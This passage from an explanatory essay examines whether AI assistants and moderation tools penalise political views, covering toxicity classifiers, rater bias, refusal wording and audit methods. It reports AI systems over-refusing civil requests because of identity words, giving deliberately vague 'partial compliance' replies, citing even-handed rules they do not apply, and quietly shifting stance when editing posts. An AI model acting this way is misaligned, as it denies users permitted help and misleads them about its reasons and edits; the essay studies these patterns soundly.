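The results for tone are more relevant to a tone rule. Qwen2.5-VL identified incivility correctly 70 percent of the time after training on the "hateful" label alone, 77 percent after the separate labels, and 82 percent after both. So a developer who wants a model to recognise rudeness should train it on examples people have labelled for rudeness.

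### Words mistaken for hostility

A model may also learn to associate hostility with particular words. The best-known example is Perspective, a free tool that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017. It scored text from 0 to 1 for toxicity. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion.

Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, tested Perspective on transcripts of three television programmes from February 2019. They compared how many speaking turns a human reader marked as uncivil with how many Perspective scored at 0.5 or higher.

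| Programme | Uncivil turns per transcript, human reader | Uncivil turns per transcript, Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| *Hannity* (Fox News, conservative) | 4.5 | 6.2 |
| *The Rachel Maddow Show* (MSNBC, liberal) | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| *PBS NewsHour* | 0.3 | 1.4 |

Perspective detected Hannity's name-calling, such as "you psychos", but missed Maddow's sarcasm. In one passage, Maddow joked that the president would soon claim to have invented rap music. People rated the passage 7.6 out of 10 for incivility, while Perspective gave it 0.10 out of 1. A moderator who relied on Perspective would have penalised one programme's style of rudeness and overlooked the other's. Human readers also found *Hannity* the least civil, so part of the gap between the programmes would remain even if Perspective scored sarcasm accurately. One programme can't represent a whole political side.

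The false alarms on *NewsHour* came instead from individual words that raised the Perspective score. Hede and colleagues put 2,671 words from the programmes into neutral sentences such as "We wrote WORD on the page." The words "gay", "Muslim", "Jew", "women" and "feminism" each raised the score of at least one sentence to 0.5 or higher, as did "killed" and "rape", which are common in news reports. Another 325 inoffensive words, including "abortion", "gun", "Republicans" and "Democrats", raised the score by less. Jigsaw had already modified Perspective to reduce errors on identity words.

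Jigsaw will close Perspective on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The 2021 results come from a version that Jigsaw has since replaced. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw retrained the tool without publishing a record of the changes. When other researchers rescored a widely used set of prompts with a later version, it rated 49 percent fewer of them as toxic.

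Similar tools still had the problem in 2024, when Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested five commercial moderation services for *Lost in Moderation* (2025). The services often treated the name of a group as a sign of hate speech, some much more than others. On one collection of statements about minority groups, Google's Natural Language service wrongly flagged 39 percent of the harmless ones, while OpenAI's service wrongly flagged 6 percent. Google's service also flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although only 200 of the 400 were toxic.

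The services also tended to flag counter-speech, or replies that challenge hate speech. This error comes closest to penalising a view. Someone who repeats a slur to condemn it may lose the post, while a prejudiced claim in polite language stays up.

Many companies now use language models as moderators, which can take more account of context, but their error rates vary widely. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) gave several models the same items from seven safety tests. GPT-5.4 mini flagged about 10 percent of the harmless items and missed 19 percent of the harmful ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, flagged 85 percent of the harmless items and missed 8 percent of the harmful ones. Hu didn't sort the items by political view, so these rates don't show whether false alarms would affect one side more.

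Cruder methods are also still used to prepare training data. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) examined a blocklist that removes any text containing one of its sexual terms, whatever the context, so it would remove a sex educator's advice as well as pornography.

### Whose idea of rudeness?

Even a model that reads context well may learn one side's idea of what is offensive. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had language models play characters to test how political identity affects moderation. The models answered a political questionnaire as each of 200,000 invented people, and the researchers picked characters with extreme views. Three models then played left-wing or right-wing characters while judging 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups. The dataset's makers had labelled every post hateful, so an ideal moderator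 would have flagged them all.

The table shows the share of posts that two of the models flagged.

| Target of the post | Llama 3.1 70B, left-wing character | Llama 3.1 70B, right-wing character | Llama 3.1 8B, left-wing character | Llama 3.1 8B, right-wing character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 69.6% | 51.0% | 66.4% | 47.9% |
| Communists | 68.8% | 55.0% | 65.0% | 43.0% |
| Conservatives | 53.9% | 61.6% | 56.2% | 42.0% |
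| Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% | 56.6% | 42.5% |

The larger Llama model and Qwen2.5 32B were more sensitive to attacks on their character's own side. The smaller Llama model flagged more of everything when it played a left-wing character. Volunteers who judged comments about abortion in a study by Ashokkumar and colleagues had similarly favoured their own side.

On a general hate speech test, the larger Llama model's average accuracy barely changed when it played characters, going from 78.0 to 78.3 percent. A company that checked only accuracy would have missed the partisan pattern. But Civelli and colleagues deliberately chose extreme characters, so their results show what a model can do when given a political identity. They don't show that assistants moderate this way by default.

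Human raters differ too, and not always in the expected direction. *Whose Judgments Count?* analysed about 500,000 ratings of online comments by 16,221 Americans. For the same comment, a liberal's odds of wanting it removed were about 25 percent lower than a conservative's. The gap nearly vanished when the analysis accounted for how toxic each person found the comment. Conservatives in this sample seem to have wanted more removals because they saw more toxicity, not because they were stricter about a given level of it.

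The same researchers simulated teams of 20 moderators to see how much the choice of raters matters. A team's removals reduced the toxicity that women perceived by 22.5 percent when men made up 10 percent of the team, and by 12 percent when men made up 90 percent. The ratings came from workers in an online labour market, who don't represent the country. The researchers also didn't record which political view each comment expressed, so the study shows that raters' standards differ but not that raters penalise views they oppose.

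A majority vote could turn such differences into a bias against a view. Suppose 80 percent of raters support rent control. Supporters call "Landlords are greedy" rude 20 percent of the time and "Tenants want something for nothing" rude 60 percent of the time, and opponents do the reverse. Overall, 28 percent of raters would call the remark about landlords rude, and 52 percent would call the remark about tenants rude. A large panel that decided by majority would label only the remark about tenants rude. With equal numbers of supporters and opponents, 40 percent of raters would call each remark rude, and the panel would accept both.

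A model trained on the unbalanced panel's labels would learn to treat criticism of tenants, but not of landlords, as rude, even though the company's rule mentions only tone. If the company kept the individual ratings instead of only the majority's verdict, it could at least see the disagreement.

### Does training for harmlessness favour the left?

Balanced raters might not be enough if the aims of training themselves favour one side. AI companies commonly try to make models helpful, harmless and honest. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that a model trained to be harmless and honest "must necessarily exhibit left-wing political bias".

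His argument about harmlessness starts from research in moral psychology. Liberals put most weight on preventing harm and on fairness, while conservatives also value loyalty, authority and sanctity. Companies train models to avoid hate speech, harassment and exclusion, which fits liberal priorities. Their guidelines don't include instructions to honour authority or tradition.

He argues that truthful models have to follow the best evidence, and that some false beliefs are more common on one side. His example is climate change denial, which is more prevalent on the far right. He also cites an experiment in which training models to be more truthful increased their left lean. On this view, a left lean is a predictable result of good training, and researchers who call it a fault are arguing against making models safe.

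There is some evidence that models lean left. *POW* (2025), for example, describes a study of 24 models in which 23 came out left of centre. Hagendorff concedes that many such studies use poor methods, especially those that give models multiple-choice questionnaires, but he thinks the evidence is convincing because so many studies agree. That inference is weak if the studies share the same flaws.

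The cause is also disputed. Hagendorff thinks the lean appears mainly when companies train models on ratings, after the models have learned from large amounts of text. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) also found a left lean in every model it tested, but suggests it probably comes from the text. Civelli and colleagues cite an experiment in which training models on more text changed their politics. If the text is responsible, a company could change a model's politics without making it less harmless or less honest.

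Even if Hagendorff is right about the cause, his account undermines the word "necessarily". He says companies leave loyalty and authority out of their guidelines, but they could add them, so the lean would result from a choice about which values to include. Hagendorff might reply that adding those values would make models less harmless, but that depends on what counts as harm.

People on both sides of most policy disputes say they are preventing harm. Supporters of rent control want to prevent evictions, and opponents want to prevent housing shortages. Opponents of abortion believe it kills a human being. An instruction to avoid harm doesn't settle any of these disputes unless the company or its raters have already decided whose harms matter more.

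Honesty is just as limited, since it can require an assistant to say that the climate is warming but not to support a carbon tax. Evidence can also favour either side. If the best studies showed that rent control reduced building, an honest assistant would have to say so, even if supporters of rent control disliked the finding.

The most important objection for users is that an assistant can hold a view and still help someone argue against it. Hagendorff says little about helpfulness, which gives a model a reason to write what the user wants. Anthropic trains Claude to be harmless and honest, yet Claude Mythos 5.1 treated nearly all the opposing requests in Anthropic's own test even-handedly. Any leaning the model may have didn't stop it from helping both sides with those tasks.

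A narrower version of Hagendorff's argument survives these objections. If a company trains its assistant to refuse intolerant content, people with intolerant views will get less help, and there may be more of them on one political side.

### From a rated example to a refused request

Suppose a town is debating whether to allow a mosque on Mill Street. A supporter asks an assistant for a polite post saying, "The council should approve the mosque, because Muslims here have nowhere to pray." An opponent asks for one saying, "The council should reject the plan, because Mill Street can't take the traffic." Both requests are civil, but only the supporter's mentions Muslims. An assistant that had learned to treat the word "Muslims" as a sign of hostility might refuse the supporter more often than the opponent, even though nobody wanted it to oppose mosques.

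Several things would have to happen for a rated example to lead to that refusal, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| Link | Shown or inferred? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive examples often name Muslims | Shown for some data | Hede and colleagues report that "islam" and "muslims" were among the most common words in one collection's racist tweets |
| A classifier treats the name as a sign of hostility | Shown | Perspective did so in 2021, and the services tested in 2024 often relied on group names |
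| Developers use the classifier to select training data or score answers | Shown for some earlier models | *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* found 29 papers that used Perspective to filter training data and 61 that used it to evaluate models |
| The assistant learns to refuse civil requests containing the name | Inferred | Small open models sometimes refuse a harmless request because of one word, but that doesn't show where they learned to do so |
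| The refusals fall more on one view | Inferred | This depends on which side uses the name more often |

Using the same classifier to filter the training data and test the finished model could also hide the problem, because the test would repeat the filter's mistakes. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues describe this loop but acknowledge their evidence for it is qualitative.

A classifier that screens requests can also block the supporter's post directly, even if the assistant would have written it. OpenAI's moderation system made this sort of error when it flagged the Wikipedia passage about a car crash.

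An auditor could test whether the word "Muslims" triggers refusals by replacing it with "worshippers" and sending both versions of the post many times. Both would politely support the mosque, so if the assistant refused the original more often, the word would be a better explanation than the tone or the view.

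## Why do people feel that their views are being suppressed?

People can believe that a company or a moderator is suppressing their views whether or not their side gets worse treatment. The supporter of the Mill Street mosque would have a real grievance if an assistant refused a polite post because it contained the word "Muslims", but someone who received a fair refusal might feel just as aggrieved.

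### The hostile media effect

People on opposite sides of a conflict can watch the same news report and each conclude that it favours the other side. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect. *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985) demonstrated it with television coverage of the 1982 massacre in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Beirut. Christian militiamen carried out the killings, but people disagreed about how much responsibility Israel bore.

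The researchers recruited 144 Stanford students. Of these, 68 called themselves generally pro-Israeli, 27 pro-Arab, and 49 neutral or mixed. They all watched the same 36 minutes of American network news and then answered questions about it.

| Average answer | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel, from 1 (biased against) through 5 (fair) to 9 (biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
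| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would become more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Vallone and colleagues proposed two explanations. People who think the truth is mostly on their side will find even a balanced report unfair. People on each side may also notice or remember different things, as the answers about favourable references suggest. The two groups still disagreed about bias after the researchers adjusted for what each thought the programmes contained, so both explanations seem to apply.

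A tenant and a landlord might both read an assistant's overview of rent control and think it gave the other side's weak arguments too much respect. Each might also remember those arguments as taking up most of the page. Knowing more about the subject might not help. In one study, students who rated themselves as more knowledgeable saw more bias against their side, but they also tended to be more emotionally involved, so the study couldn't fully separate the two influences.

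The experiment doesn't show that the coverage was fair. The neutral students' answers were closer to those of the pro-Israeli students. Vallone and colleagues advised against concluding from this that the programmes were hard on Israel, because American students who call themselves neutral may favour Israel more than they realise. The better-informed neutral students gave ratings about midway between the two sides.

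People don't always see the media as hostile to their side. Just before the 1980 presidential election, the same researchers surveyed 160 voters by telephone, and 66 percent said the media had been fair. Among those who saw a bias, 89 percent thought it went against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers showed people articles about it and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of those participants still felt strongly about either candidate.

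### The notice-dislike bias

On a forum, readers see different selections of posts, so memory influences their impressions even more. When a user complained that Hacker News was full of attacks on Google, the moderator dang replied that any large site has plenty of posts that a given reader will dislike. Readers remember those posts better than the ones they agree with, so they come to feel that the site is against them. He calls this the "notice-dislike bias" and thinks it also affects how people see moderators.

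On Israel and Gaza, for example, a user accused Hacker News's moderators of always favouring one side just after dang, one of the moderators, had answered someone who accused them of always favouring the other. In reply, dang pointed out that the site had hosted several major threads on the subject, but that moderators had left user flags in place on perhaps a hundred times as many submissions. Readers could think the site was promoting the subject if they remembered only the threads, or suppressing it if they remembered only the flagged submissions.

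In another exchange, dang conceded that moderation is uneven, mainly because moderators "don't come close to seeing everything". He also said that moderators have biases but work hard to set them aside, and that people read meaning into random runs of decisions. The user replied that Hacker News doesn't publish enough data for anyone to measure its biases.

Both fair and biased moderators would get complaints from both sides. Suppose moderators delete 4 percent of landlords' posts and 12 percent of equally rude posts by tenants. If everyone follows 50 posts by people on their own side, 87 percent of landlords and 99.8 percent of tenants will see at least one deleted. Most people on both sides will have a grievance to remember, even though tenants' posts are three times as likely to be deleted.

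The number of complaints from each side is no better guide, because one side may be larger or quicker to complain. Moderators also hear little from satisfied users. A complaint can be exaggerated but partly true. This seems to have happened on Ravelry, where conservatives overstated a bias that Shen and colleagues did find in the data.

### How Americans judge AI answers

An accusation of bias is more convincing when people on the favoured side agree with it. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall looked for such agreement by having Americans judge answers from AI models. They put 30 political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers and the death penalty, to 24 models from eight companies (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2025). Then 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations, comparing answers in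 pairs without knowing which model had written them (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did, and saw one from all eight companies, while Democrats saw one from seven. The hostile media effect may explain part of the difference in strength, but it can't explain why Democrats noticed a slant towards their own side. The companies' reputations can't explain the perceived slant either, because the answers were anonymous.

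People saw the strongest left slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as strong as in Google's. They saw the second strongest in xAI's models, despite the company's stated commitment to unbiased output. On average, Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

When the researchers told models to be neutral, people found the answers less biased and better, and were more likely to trust them and to say they would consider using the model. Polarization Research Lab adds that the instruction reduced the perceived slant most among Republicans. One Alibaba model's answer had supported abolishing the death penalty because execution allows no second chance. The answer from a Google model told to be neutral instead included strong arguments from both sides and a statement that there was no widespread consensus.

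Hall acknowledges that how slanted an answer seems doesn't show whether it is right. The study didn't test whether the models would refuse to write for one side. Its models are also from May 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may give a different impression.

### Suspicion and trust

Many Americans already suspected social media sites of political censorship before ChatGPT was released. AllSides' *Democrats and Republicans Actually Both Support These Free Speech Positions* cites a June 2020 Pew Research Center survey in which 73 percent of American adults thought these sites probably censored political viewpoints. The figure was 90 percent among Republicans and 59 percent among Democrats. People who already suspect technology companies of censorship may be quicker to see a political motive in an assistant's refusal.

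Two polls from 2026 show different partisan patterns in attitudes to AI. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, compared with 1 point in 2024. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a March survey of 1,000 adults, found that 59 percent of Republicans, 63 percent of Democrats and 67 percent of independents were uncomfortable using a chatbot to help them choose a candidate.

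These figures measure reputation and comfort, not belief in censorship, but they suggest that seeing a slant doesn't always lead to distrust. Republicans saw more left-wing slant in OpenAI's answers than Democrats did, yet a year later they had a better opinion of the company than Democrats had, though a company's reputation depends on much more than its chatbot's politics.

### What should a site remove?

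Some people may expect unfair treatment because they misjudge what their opponents want to remove. *Illusory interparty disagreement* (Solomon, Hall and colleagues, 2024) asked 3,357 Americans to imagine running a social media platform. Participants read descriptions of hostile posts about Black, Jewish, Palestinian or white people and decided whether to remove the posts or deactivate the account. The severity of the language and the writer's party also varied.

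Republicans and Democrats largely agreed on which posts to prioritize. Both were more likely to act against posts targeting Black or Jewish people than posts targeting white people, and against severe language than against mild criticism. The party of the post's writer made no difference. The main disagreement was that only Democrats prioritized posts against Palestinians over posts against white people.

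The parties disagreed more about how much to remove. For most kinds of post, Democrats were roughly 10 to 20 percentage points more likely than Republicans to act. Republicans also underestimated how often Democrats would remove attacks on white people, and Democrats underestimated how often Republicans would remove attacks on Black people. A Republican who sees an attack on white people stay up may therefore blame the moderator's politics when the moderator missed it.

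In *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025) asked 2,622 Germans and Americans to judge invented social media posts modelled on real cases. The type and severity of the message mattered most to their judgements, with some evidence that they also favoured their own group. Ashokkumar and colleagues found a clearer political bias when volunteers judged comments about abortion. Solomon and colleagues' participants showed less bias, perhaps because they read descriptions instead of the posts themselves, and knowing a writer's party is different from reading an argument you oppose.

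People can also object to removal itself, whichever side it affects. For *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) showed headlines to 1,120 Democrats and Republicans and told them that fact-checkers had found the headlines false. Democrats wanted to remove a headline 69 percent of the time and Republicans 34 percent. Democrats called removal censorship 29 percent of the time and Republicans 65 percent.

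People were not detectably more or less likely to call a headline's removal censorship when the headline helped their own party. The gap between the parties also persisted among people who agreed that the headlines were inaccurate. So someone who says a site is censoring people may mean that it removes too much from everyone. Comparing how the site treats each side wouldn't address that complaint. If an assistant refused insults against landlords and tenants equally often, people with this complaint would still think it refused too much.

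Other people may feel that a site protects them too little, and they may be right even if no moderator is prejudiced. In the simulations in *Whose Judgments Count?*, moderators matched to the American population removed a smaller share of the comments that Black users and lesbian, gay and bisexual users found toxic than of those that other users found toxic. The moderators applied their own standards, which differed from those groups' standards. Someone who kept seeing comments they found toxic might conclude that the moderators were hostile to their group.

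### The wording of a refusal

How an assistant refuses can affect how users feel about it. In the experiments in *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester et al., 2024), brief refusals without a reason frustrated people most. Participants generally liked replies that steered them towards something else.

The reason for a refusal also matters to users. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed nearly 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one. Ordinary answers won 36 percent of the time, refusals for technical reasons, such as lacking access to current data, won 16 percent, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8 percent. Ethical refusals did better when the request was highly sensitive, or when the refusal was detailed and specific to the request.

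Pasch suggests that users may take an ethical refusal as a judgement of their intentions. This can't be proved from the votes, because the two kinds of refusal followed different requests. But Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, found that chatbots tend to begin refusals with an apology and then make the matter sound more serious with language about what is proper. If a tenant asks for a rude post about rent control and the chatbot says only that the request is "inappropriate", the tenant can't tell whether it objects to the insult or to the view on rent control.

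Explanations help less when refusals are frequent. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate 18 replies to factual questions. Participants saw either zero, two or four refusals. Among those who saw two, an explanation raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. Among those who saw four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could have been chance.

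Participants in that study were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. The questions weren't political, and the explanations for the refusals cited missing or conflicting information. A moral objection to a political post might annoy people more, however well the assistant explained it.

Users seem to mind a refusal least when it doesn't look like one. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people to imagine an assigned purpose and rate replies to requests that could be harmless or harmful, depending on that purpose. People liked full answers best and flat refusals least. Among refusals, they preferred "partial compliance", a deliberately vague reply that seems cooperative but leaves out the useful details. It reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with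 a flat refusal.

User satisfaction is a poor measure of fairness because people may not complain about partial, evasive answers. An assistant that gave vague replies to one side and full answers to the other might receive far fewer complaints than one that bluntly refused both sides equally.

Some users stop talking to an assistant after a refusal, so they never find out whether a second attempt would have worked. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied chat logs in which the same model had refused some requests and answered nearly identical ones. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data for precise estimates, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, and newer assistants may differ.

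### A refusal in private

An assistant's users can't see how it treats their opponents, so a refusal may reveal nothing about bias.

Suppose an even-handed assistant refuses 35 percent of hostile posts about rent control, whether they come from supporters or opponents. A biased one refuses 35 percent of opponents' posts but only 20 percent of supporters'. An opponent has the same chance of being refused by either assistant. If they started out thinking bias and fairness equally likely, they should still think so, however many of their own posts the assistant refuses at that rate.

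To learn more, the user has to send the mirror request, which asks for a post that supports rent control and uses the same insult. The table shows how much each result should change the opponent's belief, starting from 50 percent each time.

| Result | Chance if even-handed | Chance if biased | Belief in bias afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant refuses the user's own post | 35% | 35% | 50% |
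| The assistant writes the mirror post on one try | 65% | 80% | 55% |
| The assistant refuses the mirror post in exactly 10 of 50 tries | 0.9% | 14% | 94% |

So even a user who tries the opposite view will learn little from one attempt. The calculation also assumes that the two posts are well matched, the attempts are independent, and the assistant follows one of these two patterns.

Screenshots of refusals spread online because a user who gets a good post has little reason to publish proof that the assistant wrote it. Supporters and opponents of rent control could each collect dozens of refusals of their own requests without learning which side the assistant refuses more often. The assistant's explanation may not help either, since models have refused requests about one political leader by citing general rules that they didn't apply to others.

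Published audits can make the comparison for users, but their results may not match what users experience. Feldmann and Gosain (2026) sent sensitive statements to ChatGPT and Gemini through their websites and through the programming interfaces that developers use. Both moderated more cautiously on their websites, so an audit through a programming interface could miss refusals that ordinary users receive.

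## How can an assistant decline a tone and still help with the view?

If a tenant asks for a post that supports rent control and calls landlords parasites, an assistant can leave out the insult and still argue for rent control. Whether it does so depends partly on its developer's rules, which are usually more about political neutrality than rudeness.

### The rules in force

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document, the Model Spec, and announced the current version in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance, and that a model's style should now adapt to what people prefer. The model should still approach questions objectively by default. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI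 rulebook around five core values* that it can take a side when asked, but it shouldn't guess which side a user wants to hear.

These defaults separate view from tone fairly well. A user who asks for a post against rent control should get one, and the answer to a furious question should have the same substance as the answer to a polite one. OpenAI had similarly written in its 2025 work on political bias that a model "may mirror the user's tone" but must keep its reasoning and coverage neutral. Neither rule settles whether the assistant should write "parasites". The tenant's preferred style includes the insult, but it arguably breaks the relevant social norms that models must also follow under the new Spec.

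A rule about viewpoints can leave it unclear whether tone is covered too. OpenAI has told its models to "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum". When it had a model rank answers by how well they followed the Spec, OpenAI acknowledged that people could interpret this sentence in many ways. It might cover only the tenant's position, or the insulting version too.

Anthropic's constitution describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, including a willingness to make the strongest case for positions Claude doesn't hold. But Anthropic has also published some of the traits it has trained models on since early 2024. One begins "I do not generate rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views" and also excludes rhetoric that could "sow division" or serve as political advertising. A good post about rent control is supposed to change people's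 minds, so whether this trait rules it out depends on what counts as "unduly".

"Sow division" is harder still to apply. It would be a rule about tone if it only banned name-calling, but a courteous proposal to abolish private renting might divide a town more than any insult, so a rule against division tends to count against proposals that many people oppose. Claude doesn't seem to follow the trait literally, since it writes persuasive essays for both sides in Anthropic's own audit. Anthropic calls this kind of training experimental and says it regularly revises the traits.

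xAI's social network, X, has published its instructions for a feature in which Grok explains users' posts. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, quote an instruction to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". "Based", slang for unapologetically frank, describes a tone, but challenging mainstream narratives is a matter of viewpoint because it favours whichever side is out of the mainstream.

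The US government has rules for the AI it buys. A July 2025 executive order demands "ideological neutrality" and "truth seeking", as Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* notes. The order makes an exception for partisan content that the user prompts, so it doesn't stop an assistant from writing for one side on request. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to write both principles into their contracts, but neither principle mentions insults.

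| Phrase | Where it comes from | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| "may mirror the user's tone" | OpenAI, 2025 | Tone |
| "any point on the opinion spectrum" | OpenAI's Model Spec | Viewpoint; unclear on insults |
| "targeted manipulation of political views" | OpenAI's Model Spec, early 2025 | Persuasion |
| "unduly alter people's political views" | Anthropic's traits | Persuasion |
| "sow division" | Anthropic's traits | Unclear |
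| "neutral terminology over politically-loaded terminology" | Anthropic's ideal behaviours | Wording, which can also signal a viewpoint |
| "challenging mainstream narratives" | X's instructions to Grok | Viewpoint |
| "ideological neutrality" | US executive order | Viewpoint |

The phrase about manipulation comes from a list of rules in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. It refers to targeting, so it doesn't necessarily cover a post for the general public.

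Some rules restrict a viewpoint openly. Libertarian Guide's *AI Should Empower People to Explore, Debate, and Create Without Arbitrary Restrictions* points out that the early 2025 Spec was not entirely viewpoint-neutral, because it barred content that praised or aided violent extremist agendas but allowed criticism of them. A company can defend that restriction more easily than a vague rule against divisiveness, because users can see which view it excludes.

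### Four responses to one request

An assistant has at least four ways to respond to the tenant. The table shows how each would work for the tenant and for a landlord who wants a post that opposes rent control and calls tenants parasites.

| Response | For rent control | Against rent control |
|---|---|---|
| Write it as asked | "Rent control keeps people in their homes. The landlords fighting it are parasites." | "Rent control stops building. The tenants demanding it are parasites." |
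| Write the case without the insult | "Rent control keeps people in their homes. The landlords fighting it put profit before families." | "Rent control stops building. The tenants demanding it put their own cheap rent before everyone still looking for a home." |
| Ask what the user wants | "Should this insult landlords, or criticise them harshly?" | "Should this insult tenants, or criticise them harshly?" |
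| Refuse and name the reason | "I won't call landlords parasites, but I can argue for rent control as forcefully as you like." | "I won't call tenants parasites, but I can argue against rent control as forcefully as you like." |

Writing the post as asked helps the user most, and it is neutral if the assistant does the same for both sides. But the assistant then produces abuse about people who have no say in the conversation.

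The rewritten posts are still harsh. Each accuses the other side of selfishness, a claim readers can dispute. Replacing the accusation with "some landlords may have concerns about rent control" would remove much of the user's view along with the insult. An assistant should also tell the user that it softened the post. If it doesn't, it evades part of the request, and a user in a hurry may publish something they didn't mean.

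A clarifying question is useful when the request is ambiguous. "Make it brutal" could mean brutal arguments or brutal language. But the tenant named the insult, so asking whether they want it only delays the post. A question can also help someone reconsider. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage suggesting that a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility, but it shouldn't decide for the user because it predicts regret. By that standard, an assistant could ask the tenant once whether the insult will help, but shouldn't keep asking.

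If an assistant refuses explicitly and gives an accurate, specific reason, users know what they can change. But they still have to send another message to get the post, and some give up instead.

When a user asks for a post containing a simple insult, the best response is usually to write the post without it and say so in one sentence, such as "I left out 'parasites'." The user gets the argument at once and can put the word back. That wouldn't work for a request to dox a landlord or urge tenants to burn an office, because changing the words wouldn't remove the harm. The assistant should decline that part and offer to argue for the policy.

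### Two checks on a refusal

Two further requests help show whether a refusal is about tone. The mirror request keeps the insult but reverses the viewpoint. If the assistant writes it, the assistant isn't applying its tone rule evenly. The other keeps the viewpoint but drops the insult. If the assistant still refuses, the insult wasn't the only obstacle.

| Does it refuse the mirror request? | Does it write the post without the insult? | Likely explanation |
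|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A tone rule for both sides |
| No | Yes | A tone rule for one side |
| No | No | A viewpoint rule |
| Yes | No | A topic rule, or a tone rule plus a viewpoint rule |

Asking for a civil post for the other side would settle the last case. If the assistant writes that post but not the user's civil post, it is refusing the user's view. Each request needs several tries in new conversations.

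The second check works only if the civil version keeps the accusation. For example, an assistant that refuses to write "landlords are greedy parasites" has to write "landlords are greedy", not just "rent control has benefits".

The second check can't be used on requests that contain no insult to remove, such as a polite proposal to take the vote away from people on welfare.

A developer could run both checks automatically on a sample of refused requests, using a model to write the mirrored and civil versions. Telling the assistant to imagine the mirrored request before it answers might help, but the developer couldn't rely on its prediction of how it would respond, because models have cited even-handed rules that they didn't follow.

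### What rewriting does to a view

Removing an insult is useful only if the rest of the message stays intact. In an encouraging 2023 study in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Lisa Argyle and colleagues recruited 1,574 people and paired those who disagreed about gun control for online chats. In some chats, GPT-3 suggested ways for one person to rephrase a message before sending it, such as making it more polite or acknowledging the other person's point. The writer could accept a suggestion, edit it or send the original.

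The suggestions improved the tone of the chats and how people rated them, without detectably changing participants' views on gun control. But the writers could compare each suggestion with their own words and reject any that misrepresented them, so the result is weaker evidence for an assistant that returns only its own version.

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested AI editing more directly in May 2026. They asked nine models (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and eight open models) to turn human-written arguments into social media posts and to improve existing human-written posts, while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. The arguments and posts covered 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and feminism.

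The researchers measured changes in stance by training classifiers to score each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), then subtracting the original's score from the edited version's. In the main analysis, they kept only edits that stayed on the writer's side, since few people would publish a post that contradicted their view.

The edits still shifted the posts' stance. When Google's Gemma 3 12B improved posts from Twitter, it moved them towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it moved them towards "against". The other models showed broadly similar patterns, though some had no clear effect on particular topics. A model's stated opinion predicted the direction of its edits only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.41. Models expressed favourable opinions of atheism, for example, but their edits tended to move posts against it.

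An edit can make both sides sound less certain without shifting the average towards either. For example, if it moves a supporter's post from 0.9 to 0.8 and an opponent's from 0.1 to 0.2, the average shift is zero. Gemma's average shifts were not zero, so its edits favoured one side of each topic. A simple left-wing bias is an unlikely explanation, because the topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Polishing may make posts sound more positive about whatever they discuss, and the classifiers could have scored that as support.

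Even a small shift could matter if many people used the same editor. Tsirtsis and colleagues modelled a network in which people hold partly to their original opinion and partly follow what others post. If everyone uses the AI and people are equally stubborn and influence each other evenly, the long-run change in average opinion is

long-run change = one-off shift × (1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

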